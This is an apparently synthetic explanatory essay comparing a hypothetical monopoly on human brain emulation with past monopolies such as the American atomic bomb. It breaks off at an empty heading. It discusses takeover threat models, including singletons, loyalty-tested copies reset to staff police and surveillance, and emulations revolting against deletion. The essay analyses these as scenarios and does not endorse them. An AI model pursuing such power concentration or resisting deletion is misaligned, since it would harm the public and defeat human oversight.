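# A sole brain emulation project compared with historical monopolies over decisive technologies

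## What is a sole brain emulation project, and why compare it with past monopolies?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind on a computer. Researchers would scan a person's brain and use the scan to build a computer model that reproduces how the brain works, closely enough to think and act as that person would. Each running copy of such a model is called an emulation. A sole brain emulation project would be a company, state or consortium with an emulation monopoly, meaning that only it could make and run human emulations.

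Nobody is close to having a sole brain emulation project. The comparison with past monopolies is worth making in advance because the project's holder would own a workforce it could copy at will, and might use it to gain power over everyone else. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Whole brain emulation*, expects rapid economic growth if the technology works. It counts a stable totalitarian order among the worst outcomes, since people who run as software would not age or die and could keep their values in force for a very long time.

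There is no direct evidence about how a monopoly on brain emulation would turn out. The closest indirect evidence comes from a few cases in which only one party had a powerful technology: the American atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, secret advances in making and breaking codes, and periods when one country or firm controlled access to orbit.

### What an emulation would require

"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole field, calls a model a simulation if it matches the brain's outputs, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style, but when asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one.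 An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. By this test, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), is working towards a simulation. Its team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, and that kind of imaging cannot distinguish single neurons.

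Emulating a human brain requires a scan, a model of how neurons behave, and computers to run the emulation. The scan must show every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, a process that destroys the brain. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain. The images alone would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, for a human brain.

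A wiring diagram does not show what the neurons do. It omits the strength of each synapse, the time a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of each cell, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Researchers estimate these by recording living neurons and adjusting the equations for each digital neuron until it fires like the real one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat recording as a separate capability, and it is the least advanced one. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with about 300 of them. For human brains, researchers hope to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. The model must also include plasticity, the changes in wiring that come with experience. Without it, an emulation could not form lasting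 memories after the scan.

Computing seems to be the best understood requirement. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) explains that the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan and give each neuron only a fraction of its real synapses. The run shows that machines can handle that many neurons, but it is not evidence that anyone knows what to load into them. Most accounts also include a simulated body and surroundings, so that the mind has something to sense and act on.

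### Copying, saving and speeding up a mind

Much of the strategic interest in brain emulation comes from the fact that an emulation's state would be a file, whereas a living brain's state cannot be separated from its tissue. The file would be very large and would hold the strength of each connection, the voltage of each neuron and whatever else the model tracks.

The owner could copy the file and start it on a second set of machines. The two copies would share every memory up to the moment of copying and diverge afterwards. A project that persuaded one excellent chip designer to be scanned could staff a department with as many copies of that designer as its computers could run. The owner could also save an emulation by storing its file at a chosen moment and restarting from it later. A manager could save an emulation when it was rested and fully briefed, then start every new copy from that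 point. If a copy had a bad week, the manager could restore it to its state before that week and run the week again, though the copy might object.

An emulated mind's speed depends on its hardware. If a computer ran the model ten times faster than a brain works, the mind would experience a year in about five weeks. The extra speed would not shorten processes in the outside world, so a month-long experiment on living tissue would still take a month, which would feel like ten months to the emulated mind.

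### Where the technology stands in 2026

The adult fruit fly is the most complex animal with a finished connectome. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. The map took Google and the Janelia research campus a decade.

Six months earlier, the startup Eon Systems started an argument about what such maps amount to. It released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Its chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the claim and Eon's next target, a mouse brain within two years.

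Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited result than the publicity did. The team joined an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. In the brain model, each of about 140,000 neurons adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The software passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Of the neurons that run from brain to body, a few are used to control turning and one to control forward speed. Separate controllers, trained beforehand to imitate real flies, move the legs. The simulation largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

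The virtual fly's walking is weak evidence of an upload. As the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out, a body that can already walk will make almost any signal look like a fly's behaviour. Researchers at the University of Washington illustrated this in *The digital sphinx*. They attached the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Their peer reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted a control, because nobody had checked whether a random network would do as well as the worm's, and worms produce rhythms of their own that might suit walking. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, as saying he had advised the company, in vain, not to declare a fly uploaded without very good evidence.

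Better evidence came in October from a different group's paper, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an untrained model from the wiring of a female fly's brain and nerve cord and put it in a virtual body. It steered around obstacles to 95 percent of the odour sources in its arenas, but only 18 percent when they shuffled the connections while keeping the number per neuron the same. This control, which the earlier demonstrations lacked, shows that the model's navigation depends on the measured wiring. However, a fixed rule still turned the model's output into steps. The signal for an escape jump also died out before it reached the muscle's neuron, because the map does not record an electrical junction that helps carry the signal in a real fly. Any odour activated 68 percent of the cells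 that encode smells for learning, against 5 to 10 percent in a living fly, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse by hand.

None of this meets Schons's minimum for an emulation, which includes plasticity, hormones and some cells other than neurons. Schons knows of no model of any animal that meets it. The fly models are best described as partial emulations of certain circuits rather than "uploads".

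Mammals are much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in detail is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole. The largest human piece is the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. *Scaling connectomics*, a 2023 plan from the research funder Wellcome, made a whole mouse connectome a goal for the following 10 to 15 years and put the cost of human proofreading alone at $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough, though the same essay elsewhere puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. The estimates have fallen mainly because a Google program cuts the proofreading by a factor of about 80.

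Forecasts for human brain emulation rest on expert judgement, so they vary. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that full emulations of flies and larval zebrafish could come in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. But according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, much of the fly neuroscience community had thought that even uploading a fly was decades away. Schons guesses that a human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a doctoral student who works on brain mapping says there is no consensus on how much detail is good enough, which makes any date uncertain. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule greatly, since chemistry sets the pace of much of the laboratory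 work. That may be right about staining and slicing, but software sharply reduced the largest item in Wellcome's budget within about two years, so human emulation could also come earlier than Schons guesses.

Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, assembled from many people's data and without any particular person's memories. A project might therefore have a working human-type brain some years before it could copy a chosen expert, and only copying experts would supply a workforce that is already trained.

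### The terms of the comparison

A party has a monopoly on a technology while it can do something important with it that no rival can do. Its lead is the time between its first success and the first comparable success by a rival. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, a lead of a little over four years.

Conversion time is how long the holder of a new technology needs to turn it into power that rivals cannot resist. If a project starts its first emulation in January, and the copies need until the next January to design a weapon that no one can withstand, its conversion time is a year. A ten-year lead would give the project more than enough time to finish the weapon, but if the lead is six months, a rival will have its own emulations before the weapon is ready.

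The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two possible outcomes of such a project. A decisive strategic advantage is superiority, in technology and other areas, sufficient for complete world domination. A state that could disable every other country's forces before any of them could strike back would have one. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no rival can challenge, such as a global dictatorship or a world government able to enforce its laws everywhere. If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage chose not to use it, no singleton would follow.

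Rivals and holders of a lead can act early, through preventive war or credible commitments. Preventive war is an attack to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, when there is no imminent threat, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would be visible, harmful to whoever made it, or impossible. For example, a state can make a believable promise about how many missiles it will keep by letting foreign inspectors count them.

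### How one project could end up alone

A state could run a sole brain emulation project in secret, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. A large government could afford tens of billions of dollars, but the staff would be harder to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so if a programme hired a large share of them, their absence from conferences would be noticeable.

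A company could simply be the first to achieve brain emulation. Eon has announced this goal, but the connectome, brain model and body for its simulated fly all came from published research, which shows how little a leading firm may own. A company's monopoly would cover only the steps it had worked out itself and kept private.

In a licensed consortium, one or more governments would authorise a single group of firms, universities or states to make human emulations and legally bar everyone else from trying. The field already works largely through partnerships, such as Google's with Janelia, but these publish their brain maps for anyone to use. A licence would end that openness, but only as far as the governments behind it could enforce it.

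### Why these cases

The atomic bomb is the obvious comparison for the power of a sole emulation project. It was the one modern technology that seemed able to win any war for its only owner, and the United States knew this when it was that owner. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The plan is the nearest precedent for a licensed consortium on a world scale.

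The comparison includes cryptography because bombs are a poor guide to technologies that can be stored in a file. A method for making or breaking codes is knowledge, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and someone else can rediscover it. British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, in the early 1970s and kept it secret. American academics published the idea in 1976. An emulation project could lose its monopoly through either theft or rediscovery. These cases are a biased sample because a secret lead enters the historical record only after it is revealed.

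Space launch is an example of control over a physical service. In the early 1970s, France and West Germany could build a communications satellite but needed an American rocket to put it in orbit, so they had to accept American terms. An emulation project might well prefer a similar arrangement, renting out its emulations' work and never releasing the files.

We can compare such different episodes by asking how long each lead lasted, what ended it, how its holder used it, and what limited that use.

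## How much power would the only emulation project have?

The power of a sole emulation project would depend mostly on how many emulations it could run, how fast they thought and what each one cost. Millions of fast, obedient copies might do more research than the rest of the world combined, while twenty would amount to a small, extremely expensive staff. Serious arguments support both figures, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about computing costs.

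The higher figure comes from a November 2008 exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprinted. ("Foom" is slang for sudden, runaway growth in an AI's abilities.) Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described how he expected emulation to arrive. Carl Shulman, who later wrote about emulation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Hanson had badly underestimated the leading project's advantage.

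### Hanson's race and Shulman's workforce

Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" describes a race among many projects. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. When one succeeded, investors would put large sums into its competitors. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the winner would be much more than a year ahead.

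The first emulation would probably cost more to run than a human worker earns. Its makers would try shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson thought they would soon cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, after which further savings would be hard to find. Once an emulation cost less than workers in some profession, a project would start selling the emulation's labour, even if that risked leaking the project's methods. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product. The leading project could earn trillions of dollars, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson did not see how it could take over the world.

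Shulman replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He argued that the leading project would be the main user of its own emulations. As soon as an emulated engineer cost less to run than a human engineer cost to hire, the project could fill its laboratories with copies. It could train one copy in a subject at high speed, then duplicate it many times. Computing hardware, rather than the supply of experts, would then limit progress. Each software improvement would let the same machines run more engineers, who would find the next improvement.

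The project would still need computers to run its emulations. Shulman expected a government to seize the technology as soon as it learned of it, then give the project a large part of the country's server farms, enough for "many millions of copies" at human speed. If a firm managed to escape notice, it could sell music, books and games made by its emulations, or strike private deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who could lend it computing time.

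### The growth model

Shulman described the loop with three quantities. Knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that anyone has spent on improving emulation design. Hardware, h, is the amount of computing power the project has. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises with knowledge. The project has h × e researchers at work, and each of them adds one researcher-year per year, so knowledge grows at the rate

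ds/dt = h · e(s).

Shulman did not specify e(s), and a reader of the original post asked for someone to explain it with equations. A simple choice is e = c·sᵃ, where c is a constant and the exponent a measures how well research pays off. If a is 1, doubling all past research doubles efficiency. If a is ½, the same doubling raises efficiency by only 41 percent, and if a is 1½ it nearly triples it. Starting from knowledge s₀, the equation has these solutions:

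- For a below 1, s = [s₀¹⁻ᵃ + (1 − a)hct]^(1/(1−a)). Growth continues forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- For a equal to 1, s = s₀ · exp(hct). Knowledge doubles at regular intervals.
- For a above 1, s = s₀ / [1 − (a − 1)hc·s₀ᵃ⁻¹·t]^(1/(a−1)). Each doubling takes less time than the last, and s becomes infinite at a finite date.

Suppose a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware to run 10,000 researchers. The table shows how much its knowledge would multiply in a year, and what would happen if it had ten times the hardware.

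| Exponent | Original hardware | Ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| a = ½ | 2.25 times after a year | 36 times after a year |
| a = 1 | 2.7 times after a year, doubling every 8 months | 22,000 times after a year, doubling every 25 days |
| a = 1½ | 4 times after a year, infinite after 2 years | Infinite after about 10 weeks |

In every case, ten times more hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but it never moves a project from one row to another. Shulman wrote that a tenfold increase over the hardware needed for steady doubling would cause an immediate explosion. If a is 1, that fairly describes the practical result, since a doubling time of 25 days would leave rivals little time to react. If a is ½, even a superpower's server farms would produce only a burst of progress that then slowed down. The exponent therefore matters more than the hardware, and nobody has measured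 it for emulations. Hanson expected the easy savings to run out, which amounts to predicting that a would fall as research went on.

The nearest measurement is for AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) estimates that each doubling of cumulative research on AI software doubles the software's efficiency 1.07 times, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate is almost exactly on the dividing line. Unlike Shulman's equation, Tadepalli's model discounts for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The discount might be large for a project staffed with copies of one engineer, who would presumably have many of the same ideas.

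Growth above the dividing line need not be instantaneous either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a case in which AI software first doubles in quality in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 24 percent less time. In that case, the growth rate takes about 17 months to increase tenfold. If an emulation project followed that curve and had the one-year lead Hanson allowed it, then by the time the first rival appeared, its software would be about 13 times better than at the start. That is a large advantage, but a rival could still hope to catch up.

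Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats infinities like those in the bottom row as a sign that something outside the model must take over first, so they are not forecasts. He shows that growth can run to infinity only if the time taken by each trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. An emulation project would have to check that each cheaper version stayed sane over days or weeks of experience, and more researchers could not shorten that test much. Experiments also use computing power. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if extra researchers are a poor substitute for experiments, research output hits a ceiling however many researchers there are. This problem would be severe for an emulation project, because its test subjects and staff would compete for the same chips.

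### Would profits buy a permanent advantage?

Hanson told Shulman that his argument rested on "a basic economic confusion". A project whose emulations earn more than they cost makes a profit, but other people also have money to invest in research. An advantage in making emulations does not automatically bring an advantage in making cheaper ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who was Hanson's main opponent in the wider debate, replied that the first advantage does bring the second when the emulations are the researchers, because whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research.

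Hanson's answer was opportunity cost, the income an owner gives up by using something instead of selling it. Suppose a copied engineer costs $20 an hour to run and outside customers would pay $200 an hour for its work. If the project keeps the copy in its own laboratory, it gives up $200 an hour in income, so the copy's work costs it as much as a human's would cost a rival. Hanson added that if firms gained much by supplying themselves at cost, they would join together in large cooperatives. In practice, conglomerates are usually more efficient after they split up.

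The economist James Miller imagined two firms, A with a cheap emulation design and B with an expensive one. A would get more out of each dollar. But if investors expected B to be profitable in the long run, B could raise all the money it wanted, so A would have no financial advantage.

Shulman replied that the project would do better to keep its cheap design secret and improve it than to sell the technology. While it alone knew the design, each dollar it spent on research would achieve far more than a rival's dollar. If it sold the technology, it would probably lose that sole knowledge, since intellectual property rights are insecure, and competition would then drive prices down. Shulman also argued that borrowing depends on lenders believing that courts will make the borrower repay. A government might seize the technology once word got out, and no court could force the borrower to pay if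 its research succeeded completely.

Hanson's argument works best if hardware is scarce. When a project can run only a fixed number of copies, each copy used for research is one fewer for customers, so an hour of its time costs the project $200 in lost sales. But if the project can rent more machines at $20 an hour, it can serve every customer and still add researchers at $20 an hour each. Miller's argument accounts for a rival's funding but not for the supply of engineers. The field has fewer than 500 specialists today, so even a rival with unlimited funds might be unable to hire enough engineers to match a modest number of copies.

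Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about what kind of technology emulation was. Hanson saw it as one more way to lower costs, which firms and states would adopt because it paid. He said it was nothing like nuclear weapons, which are good only for war. Shulman thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than let a firm develop emulation unsupervised, because emulation would wipe out most people's wages and upset the balance of military power.

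### An army of copies

Copied minds could be useful to governments as well as for research. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that copying could solve every ruler's problem of finding enough people to trust. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

The project would begin by scanning people who were already loyal. It could then test copies of them for as long as it liked, using psychological examinations, staged temptations and direct inspection of the running software. It would save a version that passed and start every copy from that saved state. Each copy would work only for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, so that none had time to change its mind. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with these copies, and perhaps assign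 one to watch each resident. Shulman thought the government could use the copies to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, protect a liberal constitution or set up a permanent totalitarian state.

The plan needs emulations that accept deletion. Shulman noted that more than a third of the philosophers in a 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. An emulation with that view might think of deletion as losing a day's memories. Other emulations might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, because another copy would carry on with their projects.

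Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values unite small groups, such as teams and firms, much better than large ones, such as nations. Evolution has already shaped people to be loyal team members, so making them more loyal might reduce their mental agility somewhat. He also thought that short-lived copies would innovate less. It may be impossible to merge what copies learn in different jobs into one mind, and if they all restart from the same state, they never adapt. Contracts and property rights could provide most of the same cooperation more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

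Shulman had already raised a difficulty with that last idea in the 2008 debate. In Hanson's emulation economy, new and better-trained copies would keep replacing old ones, which would lose their hardware and die. If millions of copies of a programmer named Alice were about to lose their jobs to copies of Bob, the Alices would have a strong reason to revolt. Human owners could keep their wealth only if emulations accepted deletion. Shulman argued that if owners could make emulations that obedient, a government could also use obedient emulations to build a singleton.

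This is a good reply to Hanson's faith in contracts, but it doesn't address how resets would slow innovation. The growth model depends on researchers accumulating knowledge, which frequent resets would erase. Shulman proposed saving a new version after each period of learning, but the project would then have to test that version's loyalty again. Resets suit guards and inspectors better than scientists. A project that wanted both security and rapid progress would probably need some emulations that it could not keep resetting.

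### What would an emulation cost to run?

The 2008 exchange contained only guesses about running costs. djbinder (2026) estimated them in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, using the more realistic of two brain models in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. A simple program would update each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so djbinder assumes better software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it.

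With that software, memory becomes the main constraint. The chips must hold the current state of every synapse, about two petabytes (two million gigabytes) even after the project drops the weakest ones. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* also identifies memory as one of the two main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains, the other being the connections between chips.

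The connections also limit speed. The emulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed they have 20 microseconds for each step, and computing the neurons takes about 11 of them. At ten times human speed they would have only 10 microseconds, less than the neurons alone need. This limit reduces how much thinking the project could do during a lead. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagined a project with a four-year lead, like the one the United States had with the atomic bomb. Emulations running a thousand times faster than people would have four thousand years to think in that time, but at five times human speed they would have twenty.

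djbinder takes the number of AI chips in the world from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. The memo's figure for the end of 2026 is 40 million. These projections seem roughly right, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million in January 2026 and the memo's figure for that month was about 18 million. One percent of the 2026 stock would run 20 emulations, which at five times human speed would do the work of about a hundred people. The entire stock would run 2,000, which would do the work of about ten thousand.

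Shulman's "many millions of copies" is out of reach on these figures. Ten million emulations would need 200 billion chips, or 5,000 times the 2026 stock. Part of the gap arises because Shulman's loop begins only when an emulated engineer is cheaper than a human one. In the memo, an hour of an emulation's thinking costs between $8,000 and $40,000, against about $200 for a senior professional, so the cost would have to fall by a factor of 40 to 200 before the loop began. Even then, $200 would rent only 100 chips for an hour, so the world's 2026 stock would support about 400,000 emulated workers.

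The amount of biological detail an emulation needs makes an even larger difference. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirement "radically uncertain" and cite a 2008 roadmap whose estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. The memo's central case needs about 6 × 10¹⁷. If 10¹⁵ were enough and memory were not a problem, about eight chips could run a mind, and the 2026 stock of chips could run five million minds. The most likely way to reduce the requirement that far would be to train a smaller neural network to imitate a full emulation. djbinder thinks this might reproduce a person's next few seconds of behaviour but doubts that it would capture how someone develops over months or years. The smaller network might also be a simulation rather than an emulation, since it need not work the way the brain does.

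The number of emulations the project could run also depends on the date. AI 2027 projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027. If that pace continued, the stock would be 5,000 times larger within eleven years, well before most people expect human emulation. Power supplies and money would probably slow this growth first. Still, the memo's figures are much better evidence against millions of emulations in the 2020s than against millions in the 2040s.

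High costs would also weaken a monopoly by giving rivals advance warning. In "Billion Dollar Bots", his contribution to the 2008 debate, Miller suggested that the first emulation might run on billions of dollars' worth of rented hardware and think ten times more slowly than a person. Everyone would then expect cheap emulations to follow, and he thought governments would spend trillions to get them first. The owner of the first emulation would face many competitors before it had a useful workforce.

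### Advanced AI would probably come first

Hanson's scenario assumed emulation without any other machine intelligence, which now looks like the weakest assumption in the debate. Tadepalli notes that AI companies already use AI to speed up their research. By most estimates, a human emulation is still decades away, while djbinder expects AI with general human-level ability within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

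Such an AI could help with emulation, but some of the work would still take months. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can measure how they change with experience. The project would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse before it risked a human brain, and the human scan would take another two to four months. The memo's most optimistic total is about six months after advanced AI arrives, and more than a year is more likely. By the time a sole emulation project had its first emulated worker, its rivals could already have large numbers of AI researchers.

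The AI researchers would also be far cheaper. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. For a task such as writing a 2,000-word memo, djbinder estimates that an emulation would cost about a million times more. Better software would narrow the gap but probably not close it, because much of a brain's activity serves purposes other than abstract thought, and a faithful copy would have to reproduce that activity too. In a world with advanced AI, a project with a monopoly on emulation would therefore face competitors who could do the same work at far lower cost.

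Emulation would matter more if governments halted AI development for long enough that someone could finish an emulation. The sole project would then have the only expert workforce that anyone could copy, and it might be able to use chips that previously ran AI. It could hardly do so in secret, since a government able to enforce the halt would probably be watching large groups of chips. djbinder multiplies two rough guesses of 10 percent to estimate a chance of about 1 percent that emulations would be useful for safety and that the world would also agree on a halt. The chance that emulation would matter to a state's power could be higher, since a ruler might value loyal copies for reasons unrelated to safety.

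Emulation could also matter if AI progress stalled before AI could do original research, or if people could not trust AI to obey them. Salamon argued that emulations would be a safer starting point than AI because they are human and therefore better understood. djbinder doubts this. Small chemical changes can alter a person's mood and judgement, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might behave like someone on drugs. Engineers can also already inspect and test AI systems more thoroughly than a brain. But if a leader trusted one deputy more than any machine, the leader might be willing to pay $40,000 an hour for a copy of that deputy to supervise the AI systems that did everything else.

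## How long did the American atomic monopoly last, and what ended it?

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. It began on 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert, and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in Kazakhstan. Almost every American forecaster had expected the monopoly to last longer, although they had only one serious rival to watch and already knew how to build the weapon.

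### How the United States detected the test

The Soviet government kept its test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to build bombs faster. The Americans found out within weeks from dust in the air. Burr (2009) describes how they detected it in a collection of declassified documents. In 1947, General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests. By the spring of 1949, its weather planes were regularly flying over the North Pacific with filters that could catch radioactive debris.

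On 3 September 1949, one of these planes flew from Japan to Alaska and landed with radioactive traces on its filters. The detection system had already raised 111 alarms, all with natural causes such as earthquakes, so the air force sent up more planes to check. British aircraft picked up the debris north of Scotland, and the US Navy found it in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Chemists worked out that a plutonium bomb had exploded in the last days of August. President Harry Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Three days earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had issued a paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

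### Which date counts as the end?

The American lead arguably lasted beyond the first Soviet test in August 1949, because the Soviet Union did not yet have an arsenal. According to Burr, it had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. The US Air Force thought that Soviet bombers could reach the north-western United States and return, but that attacks further east would be one-way flights. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) dates the first Soviet intercontinental missile to 1960, a year after the first American one.

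| What the Soviet Union had | Date | Time since Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| A successful test | August 1949 | 4 years |
| A handful of deliverable bombs | End of 1951 | 6½ years |
| Bombs in quantity | 1953 | About 8 years |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1960 | About 15 years |

The political effects began with the Soviet test. Burr says it helped prompt an American plan in April 1950 to increase military spending massively, and emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. At that point the Soviet Union could hardly have dropped an atomic bomb on an enemy. The later dates would matter more to a government considering preventive war, because in 1950 the United States could still have attacked with little risk of an atomic reply.

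### What the forecasters expected

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin compares the forecasts Americans made during the monopoly. Several came from veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and of Los Alamos, its weapons laboratory.

| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
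| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the work was completely secret |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of Los Alamos | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

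Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. Of the forecasts Gordin collected, only Senator Arthur Vandenberg's was too short. In December 1945 he predicted that the Soviets would need perhaps two years, but within six months he said the secret would probably last no more than five years.

Gordin found that people with more secret information tended to predict a longer monopoly, and that the shorter predictions were closer to the truth. Groves had more secret information than anyone, including how much of the world's uranium the United States and Britain had secretly bought. He was also an engineer who had built the Pentagon, and he regarded the factories as the hard part of making a bomb.

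American industrialists reinforced Groves's view. A bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common one, or plutonium, which forms inside a uranium-fuelled reactor. Houghton reports that in June 1945 the president of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a similar plant, even with the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide said they would need at least ten years to build a plant to separate uranium-235. DuPont's estimate was fairly close, since the Soviet Union had a plutonium reactor in 1948. Groves should have based his forecast on the quicker route, because a country needs only one of the two fuels. In 1948 he was still telling magazine readers that the Soviets would have needed a decade even with complete blueprints.

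Secret information does not explain all the differences. Bethe had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos under Oppenheimer, and they must have known many of the same secrets, but Bethe expected a Soviet bomb years sooner than Oppenheimer did. Gordin also points to institutional interests. The air force, which would deliver any American bombs, favoured short forecasts, while the navy may have favoured long ones because it feared that atomic weapons would make it obsolete.

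Gordin also found that the date implied by "five years" kept moving later. Bethe and Seitz said five years in 1946, which meant 1951. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 Naval Intelligence gave 1952 as the earliest date. By 1948, the CIA thought 1953 most likely. Gordin blames the forecasters' failure to specify what they were forecasting. One might mean five years until the Soviets understood the physics, another five years until they had a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. Because they gave the same number, they seemed to agree, and nobody had to notice that the five years were always counted from the date of the latest forecast.

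The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a July memorandum to Truman, was specifically about the first completed bomb, so vagueness cannot explain the agency's error. It even predicted that the Soviets would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if they finished the first in 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the agency's estimates became more precise but less accurate over time. In October 1946 its analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953, and by 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

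The analysts relied on old geological surveys, which showed little uranium in the Soviet Union. Early in 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except extracting uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month was enough to make as much as 60 tons of the metal. The analysts trusted the surveys over the shipping records and decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore for a programme of that size.

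### Proof that a bomb would work

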